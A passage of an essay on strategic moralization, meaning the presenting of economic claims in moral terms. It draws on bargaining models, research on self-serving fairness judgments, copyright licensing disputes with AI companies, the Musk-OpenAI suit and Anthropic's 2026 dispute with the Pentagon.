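OpenAI's lawyers made much the same argument. William Savitt, who led its defense, called the suit a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor." OpenAI also argued that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever and that Musk sued because he couldn't control the company. In early 2018, he had proposed either taking a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or folding OpenAI into Tesla, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). The other founders refused.

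Musk's offer to turn OpenAI into a business under his own control is better evidence about his motives than his ownership of xAI. Someone who owns a rival company can still be right that OpenAI broke a promise, and OpenAI had its own commercial reasons for portraying him as a jealous competitor. But the offer is hard to reconcile with a principle that OpenAI must stay a nonprofit. Musk might answer that he objected to breaking a promise to donors, and that an open agreement among the founders in 2018 would have been different.

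The court dismissed Musk's claims because he had sued too late, without deciding whether OpenAI had done wrong. For each claim, the harm had to have occurred after a cutoff date, which ranged from August 2021 to August 2022. On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial, a nine-person advisory jury deliberated for less than two hours and found that he had missed the deadline. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding.

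Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. He would first have to overturn the finding about timing. xAI is pursuing an appeal in the same court in a separate case, which accuses OpenAI of poaching its engineers to obtain trade secrets. MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026) reports that xAI filed its opening brief in August.

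Musk also gave up less with his request than the size of the damages suggests. His complaint was that others had taken money that belonged to a charity, so asking to keep that money would have been awkward. As the world's richest man, he also needed it less than almost anyone.

A settlement offer might have revealed more about Musk's motives. OpenAI could have offered to transfer tens of billions of dollars to the nonprofit in exchange for keeping its leaders, structure and plan to sell shares. Musk would have had a strong reason to accept if he mainly wanted to restore the charity's money, but would have refused if he mainly wanted to slow down a competitor. A refusal would still have been ambiguous, because someone who sincerely believed Altman had looted a charity might also refuse to leave him in charge of it.

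## When it pays to present an economic claim as a moral one

OpenAI's lawyers in effect accused Musk of strategic moralization, which means presenting an economic claim as a moral one to gain leverage. An author or a landowner could do the same. Whether they would benefit depends on what moral language can get them that a plain request for money can't, and on what they would lose if the tactic failed.

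### Reputation as a reason to say "never"

The law professor Eric Posner argued in 1998, and again in his book *Law and Social Norms* (2000), that refusing to put a price on friendship is strategic. People say they would never do it, yet they drop friends who become too much of a burden and take well-paid jobs far from their families. Posner thinks they say it so that others will trust them.

McAdams (2000) explains the reasoning in *Signaling Discount Rates*, a long review of the book. Two people who deal with each other repeatedly both gain by cooperating, but each could gain more today by cheating. Someone who cares a lot about the future has more to lose by cheating, so people look for patient partners and try to appear patient themselves. In Posner's example, a relationship will be worth 10 later. A patient person values that at 9 today and an impatient person at 7. Only the patient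 person will give a gift that costs 8 to start the relationship, so the gift reveals who is patient.

Turning down money could work the same way. Suppose refusing a license costs an author $1,500 but would later bring her $2,000 from publishers and readers who think better of her for refusing. If she is as patient as the gift-giver, she values that future income at $1,800 and refuses the license. An impatient author values it at $1,400 and signs. Refusing would then be good evidence that an author is patient, but no evidence that she has a moral objection.

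Anyone can say "never," so it is less obvious why people bother to say it. Posner argues that unreliable people will claim to be completely loyal, and reliable people have to match them. No company advertises that its products are mostly good. A business partner who honestly promised not to cheat unless the gain outweighed the damage to his reputation would lose the partnership. People therefore keep making absolute claims even when hardly anyone believes them.

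McAdams doubts that people care this much about looking patient. They readily admit to putting off their taxes, overspending and struggling with credit card debt, even though they could keep quiet. He also argues that someone who wants a reputation for keeping promises can just keep them, which is easier for others to interpret than a gesture that requires a sacrifice.

McAdams also objects that Posner's model implies that people near the end of their lives should care least about sending such signals, because they have little to gain from future partners. Two of the farmers who turned down data centers, Ida Huddleston and Mervin Raudabaugh, were 82 and 86 when they refused millions. They might have wanted to protect the family name, but McAdams thinks that people today take little notice of the reputation of someone's parents. That may be less true in a farming county where everyone knows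 everyone. Even so, winning the trust of future partners is an unlikely reason for someone in their eighties to give up that much money.

McAdams's broadest complaint is that Posner accepts that people have moral beliefs but gives them no role in his theory. If people act on their convictions, they may also want to show them to others. Religious fasting can do this because it is easier for someone who expects a reward in heaven than for someone who is pretending. A refusal of money can likewise be sincere and still be meant for others to see.

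Wendel argues in *Mixed Signals* that Posner's theory achieves simplicity by giving up on describing how people experience their own lives. Someone who writes a thank-you note may be strengthening a useful relationship, but she would say she wanted her friend to know how she felt. Wendel grants that a theory without such reasons might still predict behavior accurately.

Warner's *Does incommensurability matter?*, from the same symposium as Posner's 1998 article, describes a case in which people might refuse to name a price even with no audience in mind. Suppose a town could greatly speed up its growth by allowing pollution that would leave one infant in every thousand in a small area mentally disabled. Warner thinks the town should ask whether it wants to be a society that disables infants for economic gain. He argues that this is a different kind of question, and that people misunderstand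 it if they treat the harm to the infants as one more cost to weigh against the growth.

These criticisms seriously weaken Posner's larger theory, which uses signals of patience to explain behavior ranging from table manners to voting. They are less damaging to the modest claim that some people say "never" because it makes them look trustworthy. Posner didn't test either claim statistically, which McAdams considered reasonable for a new hypothesis.

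### Imitating people who reject insults

Posner's objector is trying to impress future partners, while the objector in the bargaining model by Athanasiou and colleagues is trying to influence the payer. The model is a version of the ultimatum game in which some people reject insulting offers and others care only about money.

Suppose an AI company and an author can share a gain of $10,000. Some authors would find any offer below $3,000 degrading and refuse it, while the rest would accept anything. The company knows how common each type is but can't tell which type it is dealing with.

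If *k* is the share of authors who reject insulting offers, offering almost nothing leaves the company with an average of $10,000 × (1 − *k*). Offering $3,000 leaves it with $7,000 for certain, because everyone accepts. If at least 30 percent of authors would reject an insulting offer, the company therefore offers every author $3,000, including those who would have accepted a dollar.

An author who cares only about money can't bring this about by talking. If the company makes a single offer, she will accept whatever it is, and the company knows she could easily claim she would refuse it. But if the company will make a second offer later, she has a reason to refuse an insulting first one, because accepting it would reveal that she cares only about money, and the next offer would be close to zero.

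The table applies the paper's results to this example.

| Authors who really reject insults | First offer | Money-minded authors who would refuse an insulting first offer | Second offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $3,000 | 100% | $3,000 |
| 10% | $3,000 | 26% | Almost nothing |
| 5% | Almost nothing | 12% | $3,000 to those who refused, almost nothing to the rest |
| None | Almost nothing | 0% | Almost nothing |

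When sincere authors are rare, those who care only about money can refuse only some of the time. If they always refused, a refusal would carry no information, and the company wouldn't raise its offer. When 5 percent of authors are sincere, about 17 percent refuse the first offer, and seven in ten of those who refuse care only about money.

Faking pride earns nothing if nobody's pride is real, so an author who cares only about money wants other authors to have real pride, and she should never admit that she has none. Athanasiou and colleagues suggest that she might even have reason to raise her children to reject insults. A business that both makes and receives offers, such as a publisher that pays authors and sells to AI companies, can also gain from other people's pride. By the researchers' figures, a business that makes the offers in 70 percent of its deals still gains if the deals in which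 it receives offers are, on average, three times as valuable.

Many people are torn between the two attitudes. The paper argues that such a person has a financial reason not to settle on caring only about money, because her occasional refusals bring her better offers. She profits from believing that an offer insults her, but she isn't lying when she says it does. Observers will therefore have trouble classifying her objection as either sincere or strategic.

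Imitation works only in repeated bargaining, so it can help a literary agent but not an author with one book and one offer. An agent who turns down an insulting offer to one client can improve the company's next offer to all the others, even if that client would happily have taken the money.

### A condition for moral framing

An author deciding how to present her claim can compare a safe request with a risky one. Suppose keeping her work out of a training set is worth *r* to her and a plain request for money would earn her *p*. A moral claim would earn her a larger sum, *P*, with probability *q*. If it fails, the company goes elsewhere and she is left with *r*. On average, the moral claim earns *qP* + (1 − *q*)*r*, which is more than *p* when

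*q* > (*p* − *r*) / (*P* − *r*)

If *r* is $1,000, *p* is $2,500 and *P* is $7,000, she risks getting $1,500 less than a plain claim would bring for the chance of getting $4,500 more. Moral framing pays if it has more than a 25 percent chance of working.

She may also lose some of her reputation if she calls a deal immoral and then takes the money. If that loss costs her $3,000, success is worth only $4,000 and the threshold rises to 50 percent. If it costs her $4,500 or more, moral framing never pays.

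The threshold also depends on how well off she is without a deal:

| Value of keeping the work | Chance of success needed | Chance needed if taking the money costs $3,000 in reputation |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 36% | 63% |
| $1,000 | 25% | 50% |
| $2,000 | 10% | 25% |

People who can easily do without the deal therefore risk the least by using moral language. The business students who negotiated over a sacred forest stood by their principles more often when they had a strong alternative. People who were only bluffing would do the same, so this pattern doesn't distinguish them from people with real principles. An author whose book the company can scan anyway needs better odds to justify the gamble. If she also needs the money for rent, she may prefer a certain $2,500 even when the odds favor the gamble.

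Whether a moral claim pays also depends on how other people present theirs. If most authors describe their objections in moral terms, as Posner would expect, the company may conclude that anyone who simply asks for money will settle for little. If it then cuts its payment for plain claims to $1,500, an author who keeps $1,000 without a deal needs only an 8 percent chance of success to prefer a moral claim. Moral language could therefore spread among people who would rather have talked about money.

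### Claims that money can settle

So far, we have considered only whether a moral claim works. But its wording affects what the company does if it believes the author.

Suppose a writer tells an AI company, "You took my book without asking." The company might pay her $7,000 to settle the matter, and it is more likely to do so if it believes she means what she says.

Suppose she says instead, "My book isn't for sale at any price." A company that believes her has no reason to offer anything, and only one that suspects she is bluffing will offer $7,000, so she does worse the more convincing she is. Taking the money would also embarrass her more, because it would contradict what she said, whereas settling a complaint about theft would not. If selling after saying "not for sale" costs her $3,000 in embarrassment and settling the complaint costs her none, the complaint pays when the chance that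 the company believes her is above 25 percent, and "not for sale" pays only when that chance is below 50 percent.

Someone who wants more money from a payer therefore has a reason to speak of theft or disrespect. In the model by Athanasiou and colleagues, the people who truly reject insults will accept $3,000, so it pays to imitate them. If they refused every sum, the company would gain nothing by raising its offer, and their imitators would get nothing.

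Posner's argument, though, implies that a person who wants to impress future partners does best to say "never." An author might respond to an offer by calling it theft in a letter to the company and telling her readers that her work will never be for sale. If the company sees her public promise, she could lose the settlement.

In a negotiation with a single payer, saying "not for sale" is a poor way to get more money, so it is somewhat better evidence of principle than complaining about an insulting price. But it is almost no evidence when nobody has made an offer. Payers also don't always believe it. The developer in Kentucky responded to Tim Grosser's refusals by inviting him to name any price, so a landowner who said "never" as a tactic could have made a lot of money.

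People with real grievances also speak of theft and disrespect, often because someone has stolen from them or insulted them. This language can benefit the person using it, which is a reason to check the facts behind a complaint but not to dismiss it.

### A right to refuse and a right to be paid

In 1972, the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguished two ways the law can protect what someone owns. Under what they called a property rule, nobody may take it without the owner's consent, so the owner can name any price or refuse to sell. Under a liability rule, others may take it without consent if they pay an amount set by a court or agency. A homeowner can refuse a private buyer, but if the government uses eminent domain, she can usually only insist on compensation.

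The developer offered Ida Huddleston about $4.3 million for her 71 acres. If the land had been taken by force and a court had valued it as ordinary farmland, she would have received about $426,000, nearly $4 million less. Compensation for a forced taking generally does not account for the owner's attachment to her home.

An owner with a right to refuse can back up a moral claim by withholding her consent, which gives the payer a reason to respond. An owner with only a right to compensation will lose her property whatever she says, so she has to persuade a court or a legislature. Moral language earns her more only if they award more for moral wrongs.

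American copyright law can award more when infringement is willful. The maximum is then $150,000, which John Carreyrou and his fellow authors asked for, instead of $30,000. To qualify for the higher limit, an author has to prove what the infringer knew. How strongly she feels about AI isn't part of that test, so pretending to be outraged is of little use. Lawmakers who want to punish real wrongs without rewarding feigned outrage could likewise tie any extra payment to evidence about what the payer did.

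### How payment rules change the incentive

A fixed tariff removes the reward for moral framing. If everyone gets the same fee, *P* equals *p*, and a moral claim can't bring in more money even if it always succeeds. American songwriters already work under such a tariff. Once a song has come out with their permission, they can't stop other musicians from recording their own versions, but they receive a royalty at a rate set by a panel of federal judges.

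The drawback is that people's losses differ. Suppose the tariff is $2,500 and an author expects to lose $6,000. If she has a right to refuse, she will, and the company loses a book it would have paid $7,000 for. If she has only a right to payment, the company uses her book and she is $3,500 worse off. An author who expects to lose $500 profits by $2,000.

Under a tariff, authors also make their moral argument to the officials who set the rate. If 10,000 authors each stand to receive another $500, their organizations can afford to spend a lot to persuade officials that the current rate is unjust. But a public hearing may be a better place for that argument than thousands of private negotiations, because both sides have to present evidence.

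An AI company could also answer moral claims with something other than money. It could leave out the work of anyone who objects on moral grounds, or agree to limits on what its model produces, and reserve extra payments for authors who can document a financial loss. In the earlier example, an author who only wants money would then have no reason to pretend to have a moral objection, because she would keep her work, which is worth $1,000 to her, instead of earning $2,500 from a plain economic claim. An author who sincerely objects would get what she asked for. The license for recording songs includes some protection of this kind, because musicians may not use it to change a song's basic melody or fundamental character.

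This rule works badly for people who have suffered both kinds of harm. An author whose book a company has copied may want both an apology and $3,000, and she shouldn't have to give up one to get the other. If she expects to lose the money by calling the copying wrong, she may keep her objection to herself. Companies might also come to prefer apologies because they cost little. Some of these remedies are also worth money. A ban on imitating an author's style protects her sales, so an author worried only about sales would have a reason to present that worry as a moral one.

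Companies could also publish the terms of every deal. An author who had described a license as theft would then find it harder to sign one quietly, and in the example, moral framing no longer benefits her once the damage to her reputation reaches $4,500. The company would also have more reason to refuse concessions, since everyone else could see them and ask for the same, as in Schelling's account of commitment.

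Publishing names and amounts is hardest on sincere objectors who are short of money. A novelist who thinks AI training is wrong, but who might need a fee if she lost her teaching job, would be safer saying nothing, while a wealthy novelist with the same belief could speak freely. The company could publish amounts without names, which would protect the poorer novelist but do little to deter bluffing. Either way, people holding out for a better price would learn how much the company had paid others.

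Athanasiou and colleagues argue for a legal minimum. Suppose the law bans any deal that gives the author less than 30 percent of the gain. Inspectors check deals at random and cancel those that break the rule. If they check at least 30 percent of deals, the company has the same reason to offer $3,000 as if 30 percent of authors would refuse anything less. Authors who care only about money would all vote for this law, even though each would accept a lower offer.

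This is an exception to a principle Alan Wertheimer has defended, that banning a deal can't help the weaker party if she would benefit from it and freely agrees to it. Wertheimer recognizes the exception but doubts that it applies often, because the stronger party may walk away. That is a serious risk for authors, since an AI company can usually replace one novel with another. Inspectors would also have to know how much the company gains from each book. A minimum in dollars would be easier to enforce, but if it were $3,000, a book worth $2,000 to the company would go unlicensed, even if the author would gladly have accepted $500.

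A legal minimum payment would give authors less reason to pretend that an offer insults them, and those who do feel insulted by low offers would no longer have to give up money to keep their dignity. It would not help an author who thinks the training itself is wrong, who would still need a right to refuse.

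## Evidence that economic claims are presented as moral ones

People can have good reasons to present an economic claim as a moral one and still not do it. Evidence that they do it for gain would have to show that their interests shape their moral claims, that moral language gets them better terms, and that they use more of it when payment is possible. The evidence is strong for the first and mixed for the second, and hardly anyone has studied the third.

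### How interests shape ideas of fairness

In the 1990s, the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein and their colleagues ran bargaining experiments based on a real Texas lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. One participant in each pair played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and both read the same 27 pages of testimony. Each then privately wrote down what settlement would be fair and guessed what the judge had awarded, with a bonus for a guess within $5,000. The pairs had half an hour to settle. Delay cost both sides money, and if they didn't settle, the judge's award applied.

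When participants learned their role before reading the testimony, the motorcyclists' guesses averaged about $18,600 higher than the drivers', and 28 percent of pairs failed to settle. When they learned it only after reading, the gap shrank to about $6,900, and 6 percent of pairs failed to settle. Participants had nothing to gain by exaggerating, because the other side never saw their guesses and a wrong guess lost them the bonus. They seem to have believed their guesses, probably because they gave more weight to the testimony that helped their side.

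Asking participants to list the weaknesses in their own case helped them settle, cutting the failure rate from 35 percent to 4 percent. Explaining the bias to them beforehand didn't help.

Babcock, Loewenstein and Xianghong Wang found a similar bias in real salary negotiations. They asked the presidents of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania which other districts were comparable to their own. Average salaries were about $700 higher in the districts the unions chose than in those the boards chose, and strikes were more likely where the two lists differed most. An author who compares a $2,500 fee with the $150,000 maximum for willful infringement may be just as sincere as a company that compares it with the price of a used copy.

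People also tend to favor whichever moral principle pays them more. In 1979, the psychologists David Messick and Keith Sentis asked students to imagine that they and another person had done the same job, one for seven hours and the other for ten, and that the seven-hour worker had received $25. Equal pay would give the ten-hour worker $25 too, while pay in proportion to hours would give $35.71. Students who imagined working the ten hours themselves thought they should get $35.24 on average. When the other person had worked the ten hours, students thought that person should get $30.29 on average.

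In 2014, Peter DeScioli and colleagues tested whether self-interest affects people's moral judgments. One player divided real money with a partner, either equally or in proportion to the work each had done. Participants judged the rule that benefited them to be fairer and more moral, and changed their views within minutes as they learned which rule that was. But they stopped defending the unequal split once the researchers removed the justification for it. Self-interest seems to help people choose among principles that others would recognize, rather than invent new ones.

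### Self-deception and strategy

An author who says that a company stole her book may have believed it from the start, may have come to believe it because it helps her, or may be saying it only to raise the company's offer. Self-deception and deliberate strategy look alike from outside because both produce a moral claim that benefits the speaker and appears when she needs it. The biologist Robert Trivers argued that self-deception evolved because people who believe their own claims are less likely to give themselves away when they try to convince others.

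Researchers can test whether people believe what they argue by removing the audience or paying for accurate answers, as Babcock and Loewenstein did. Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele studied debaters at international competitions, where the organizers assign each team a side at random. The debaters persuaded themselves of factual claims that favored the side they had been given less than an hour earlier, even when accurate answers earned them money.

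Someone who believes her own moral claim may be harder to satisfy than someone who makes it only as a bargaining tactic. The tactical negotiator will settle once she thinks she has got all she can, but an author who has convinced herself that only $20,000 would be fair may turn down $15,000 and end up with nothing. Because people can convince themselves in this way, a moral claim that happens to suit the speaker's interests is poor evidence that she is lying.

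### Whether moral language wins better terms

In *No Compromise* (2017), the political scientist Timothy Ryan measured how far people saw their political opinions as matters of right and wrong. Those who moralized an issue were more opposed to compromise on it, more inclined to punish politicians who compromised and more willing to give up material gains. This was true of economic issues as well as social ones. In 2020, Andrew Delton, DeScioli and Ryan reported in *Moral Obstinacy in Political Negotiations* that moral conviction also makes people stubborn when they bargain.

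Stubbornness wins better terms only if the other side gives in. A payer who hears moral language and expects a stubborn opponent might raise the offer or go elsewhere. The talks might also deadlock, as they did for some of the business students who negotiated over a sacred forest.

Moral language can persuade people in organizations, at least when the speaker isn't asking for money. In 2019, David Mayer and colleagues found that moral language helped employees persuade managers to act on a social issue when they tied it to the organization's values, apparently because managers expected to feel guilty about refusing. By that logic, a moral complaint should be more likely to move an AI company that advertises its sense of responsibility than one that doesn't. But an author asking for a fee has an obvious stake, so a manager might feel less guilty about turning her down.

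Better evidence shows that moral language damages the reputations of people who later change their position. Tamar Kreps, Kristin Laurin and Anna Merritt ran 15 studies, with more than 5,500 participants, on how people judge leaders who change their minds. Audiences judged leaders who had first taken a moral stance to be more hypocritical and less worthy of support than those who had given practical reasons. Even people who agreed with the new position reacted this way. An objector who calls a deal immoral and then signs it can expect the same damage to her reputation.

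None of these studies compares what two objectors receive when one asks for payment in moral terms and the other asks for the same payment in economic terms.

### A missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have varied whether objectors could be paid and then measured how often they described their objection in moral terms. So there is no direct test of whether the prospect of payment leads people to present their objections as moral for strategic reasons.

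Researchers could run such an experiment by asking several hundred authors to write a letter objecting to an AI company's use of their books. They would tell a random third that the company might pay people who object, another third that it might remove their books but would pay nothing, and the rest that it would do neither. Half the authors in each group would write to the company, and half would write only for the researchers. Readers who didn't know which group an author was in would count the moral claims in each letter. If the prospect of payment increased moral language only in letters the company would read, the authors would probably be using moral language deliberately. If such language also increased in the private letters, self-deception would be more likely.

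The opposite result was possible, because money could lead people to use less moral language, just as the offer of payment for hosting nuclear waste may have led Swiss villagers to think less about duty.

### Religious objections to vaccines

Vaccination rules come close to a real-world test, because they allow only some reasons for refusing. American states require children to have certain vaccines before they start school. Most let parents decline for religious reasons, and some also accept philosophical or personal ones. Joshua Williams and colleagues reported in *Pediatrics* in 2019 that kindergartners in states that accepted both kinds of reason were only about a quarter as likely to have a religious exemption as those in states that accepted only religious reasons. After Vermont stopped accepting philosophical objections in 2016, the share of its kindergartners with a religious exemption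 rose from 0.5 percent to 3.7 percent.

Religious opposition to vaccines is very unlikely to have grown sevenfold in Vermont in so short a time. If the original 0.5 percent would have claimed a religious exemption anyway, about six in seven of the later claims came from parents who would previously have given another reason or not objected at all. Some of them may have lied, but a parent with both religious and philosophical objections could truthfully have given either, and didn't need to mention religion while the philosophical reason was enough. The change in the law clearly affected which reason parents gave, but we can't tell from this how many lied.

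When many employers began to require Covid-19 vaccination in 2021, a religious objection could save a worker's job, because federal law requires employers to accommodate sincere religious beliefs unless doing so is too burdensome. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law, received 2,111 complaints of religious discrimination in the 2021 fiscal year and 13,814 in the next. The increase is weaker evidence than the change in Vermont, because sincere objectors also had no reason to complain until their employers required vaccination.

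Conway Regional, a hospital system in Arkansas, tried to check its employees' reasons for requesting a religious exemption. Many of them objected that researchers had used cell lines derived from aborted fetuses to develop or test the vaccines. The hospital asked them to sign a form confirming that they would also avoid about 30 common medicines with a similar history, including Tylenol and Tums. Like Switzerland's longer civilian service, the form was a test of sincerity, but its results could be wrong, since an employee might sincerely object to the vaccine and never have thought about Tylenol.

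These parents and employees wanted an exemption, which has value but isn't a payment. Their behavior makes it more plausible that authors would change their reasons to fit whatever an AI company rewards, but it doesn't show how many would.

### From lawsuits to licenses

Several large companies that have accused AI developers of piracy, free riding or copying without consent have also licensed their work to AI developers. A cynic would take the licenses as proof that the moral complaint was a bargaining tactic.

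| Company | Complaint | License |
|---|---|---|
| Universal Music and Warner Music | 2024: Suno and Udio, which generate songs, copied recordings without consent or pay | 2025: both companies licensed Udio, and Warner licensed Suno |
| Disney | 2025: the image generator Midjourney pirated its characters | 2025: agreed to license more than 200 characters to OpenAI and invest $1 billion in it |
| The New York Times | 2023: OpenAI and Microsoft took a free ride on its journalism | 2025: licensed its articles to Amazon, reportedly for $20 million to $25 million a year |
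| News Corp | October 2024: the AI search company Perplexity copied its articles | May 2024: licensed its articles to OpenAI, reportedly for up to $250 million over five years |

The licenses are consistent with the complaints, because each company objected to the use of its work without permission or payment. The New York Times wrote in its original complaint that it had spent months trying to negotiate a fair price. News Corp licensed its articles and later sued a company that had no license. When the record companies sued, Mitch Glazier, the head of their trade association, said they were already working with AI developers who behaved responsibly. All of these companies used moral language about an economic claim, but they made the claim openly, and permission and payment can settle a complaint of that kind.

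Other parts of the complaints are less consistent with accepting a license. The record companies warned that machine-made songs would compete with human recordings, cheapen them and drown them out. Songs from a licensed generator can do the same. Udio agreed to keep its users' songs on its own platform and Suno agreed to limit downloads, which may reduce the harm, but the record companies now accept the remaining harm in return for money. The New York Times asked for the destruction of any models that contained its articles. That would satisfy someone who wanted no AI trained on journalism, but plaintiffs in copyright cases often ask for destruction, and the threat of it is useful in settlement talks.

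The record companies also spoke on behalf of artists, so what artists received is part of the evidence about their sincerity. Warner said artists could choose whether Suno used their names, voices and likenesses. After Universal's deal with Udio, Irving Azoff, a music manager who founded a coalition to defend artists' interests, worried that artists would get very little. If a label invokes artists' consent in court and then licenses their recordings without asking them, the artists have good reason to think it raised the issue of consent to gain leverage.

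An objector who publicly refused to license her work at any price and then signed a licensing deal would be better evidence of strategic moralization. Even then, she might only have changed her mind or needed the money.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic refused the Department of Defense's terms on moral grounds and kept refusing under threat. In July 2025, the department gave Anthropic a two-year contract worth up to $200 million. That fall, it asked Anthropic to drop its limits on military use of Claude and accept "all lawful uses." According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

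On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it didn't, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's contractors, or use a Cold War law to make it supply Claude without the limits.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered publicly two days later. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. He argued that the law hadn't caught up with AI, which can combine records the government buys legally into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life. His objection to fully autonomous weapons was more conditional, because better technology could remove it even if a higher payment could not. He thought such weapons might one day prove critical for national defense, but that today's models weren't reliable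 enough to power them, and he offered to help the department improve reliability.

The Pentagon presented the dispute as one about authority. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military had no interest in either use but wouldn't let any company dictate how it made operational decisions (Toropin and O'Brien, 2026, *Anthropic 'cannot in good conscience accede' to Pentagon's demands, CEO says*). Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, later told the court that Anthropic had wanted the department to call it in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the limits. If that is right, Anthropic would have allowed some exceptions, and it cared about who decided as well as about the use.

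Distrust was also a factor. *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon offered new wording as a compromise, but that Anthropic complained the legal language would let the military disregard the limits at will.

On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and accused the company of "selfishness." Hegseth called its stand "corporate virtue-signaling" and said its true objective was veto power over military operations. Michael wrote in a memo that the company was exploiting the negotiations for public relations. These critics were on the other side of the negotiation from Anthropic, much as OpenAI's lawyers were opposing Elon Musk when they questioned his motives. They accused Anthropic of wanting power and publicity, which is a different charge from holding out for more money.

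Others treated the refusal as a sign of principle. Law professor Lawrence Lessig called Amodei's statement "a beautiful act of integrity and principle" (Nolan, 2026, *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’*). Senator Thom Tillis was more cautious, saying that when a company resists a market opportunity because it fears the consequences, the government should listen and find out privately what the company is trying to solve.

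### What Anthropic stood to lose and gain

The contract itself was a small sacrifice. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports, citing the prospectus for Anthropic's stock offering, that government contracts bring in less than 1 percent of the company's revenue. Giving up that income alone would be about as informative as a well-paid author's refusal of $2,500.

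The penalty was potentially much larger, and Hegseth had described it before Anthropic gave its final answer. Anthropic told the court that the full restrictions could reduce its 2026 revenue by multiple billions of dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company because they were worried about the designation, and one partner switched to a competing model for a government project. A judge temporarily blocked the measures on March 26, so the company never experienced their full effect. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic still warned in its prospectus that the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases. Companies have legal reasons to list every risk in a prospectus, and plaintiffs have reasons to estimate their losses generously, so the true cost may be lower.

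Refusing also attracted customers. Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States the day after Trump's order, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). OpenAI had signed its own agreement with the Pentagon, and some ChatGPT users urged one another to cancel their accounts. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude's daily sign-ups had quadrupled since the start of the year and that its free active users had grown by more than 60 percent.

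Some of that growth came before the public clash. An Anthropic spokesperson quoted in EMARKETER's *Claude surges past ChatGPT on iOS* said Claude had ranked 42nd on February 8 and had been in the top ten nearly every day since. 9to5Mac links its first appearance in the top ten, on February 13, to a Super Bowl advertising campaign. The refusal probably helped Claude move from the top ten to first place, but it can't explain the whole increase in users.

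*Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes the refusal as commercially costly, but suggests that the surge in users shows that Anthropic's mission and market are better aligned than critics had assumed. The better aligned they are, the less the refusal reveals about the mission, because a company that cared only about profit but had built its name on safety might also have refused. O'Brien and Toropin noted before the deadline that if Anthropic gave in, it could lose the trust of the industry, especially of the talented people who had joined because of its promises.

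A small gain in reputation could have made up for a large financial penalty. If, to use invented numbers, Anthropic expected to lose the whole $200 million contract and saw a one in four chance of losing another $2 billion, refusing would cost it $700 million on average. That is less than a tenth of 1 percent of the $965 billion at which investors valued the company three months later, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). Nobody outside the company knows whether its leaders made a calculation like this, and the popularity that followed doesn't prove they had counted on it. OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's broader terms, so refusing wasn't the obvious commercial choice, though neither had relied as heavily as Anthropic on a reputation for caution.

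The private negotiations are better evidence of Anthropic's motives than its public statements are. Its military usage policy had always contained the two limits, and Amodei was defending them in emails by early December 2025, weeks before the news reported the two sides' positions in January. He may have expected the talks to become public eventually, but he wasn't yet writing for the public.

Anthropic also didn't act like a company holding out for a better price. It offered to keep working for the department with the two limits in place or to help it move to another supplier, and the court's account of the emails mentions no request for more money. Talks continued even after the designation. On March 4, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close." The next day, Amodei (2026) assured customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation wouldn't affect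 the vast majority of them. Techdirt's *Anthropic's Statement To The 'Department Of War' Reads Like A Hostage Note* called the statement "corporate groveling" and expressed dismay that the company had gone back to negotiating. But a company can negotiate over wording and still be acting on principle, as long as it keeps the limits themselves.

Whether more money would have changed Anthropic's answer is unknown, because the Pentagon increased the penalty for refusing but apparently never the payment for agreeing. Anthropic had said earlier that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position on the two uses. A company that cares only about money should treat a $2 billion penalty much like the loss of a $2 billion bonus, so Anthropic's refusal under threat is some evidence that it would also have turned down the bonus. That evidence is weaker because Anthropic could ask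 a court to cancel the penalty but could not have recovered a declined bonus that way.

### Two courts on the same refusal

Judges have disagreed about what the government was punishing. On August 27, 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. The court pointed out that the department had worked with the company under the same limits for two years and kept seeking a deal after calling the company a security risk.

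On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a separate designation under another law. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority concluded that the designation was a response to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and was unrelated to its public advocacy. The department can therefore exclude Anthropic from its contracts under that law, but the California court's injunction still blocks the broader measures.

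On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the court will probably agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

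Neither court had to decide whether Anthropic refused on principle. The California court treated the company's statements as protected speech because they concerned a matter of public importance, and that reason applies whatever the speaker hopes to gain. The D.C. Circuit's majority held that a supplier can be a risk without hostile intent, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent, but a company without malice can still act mainly for profit.
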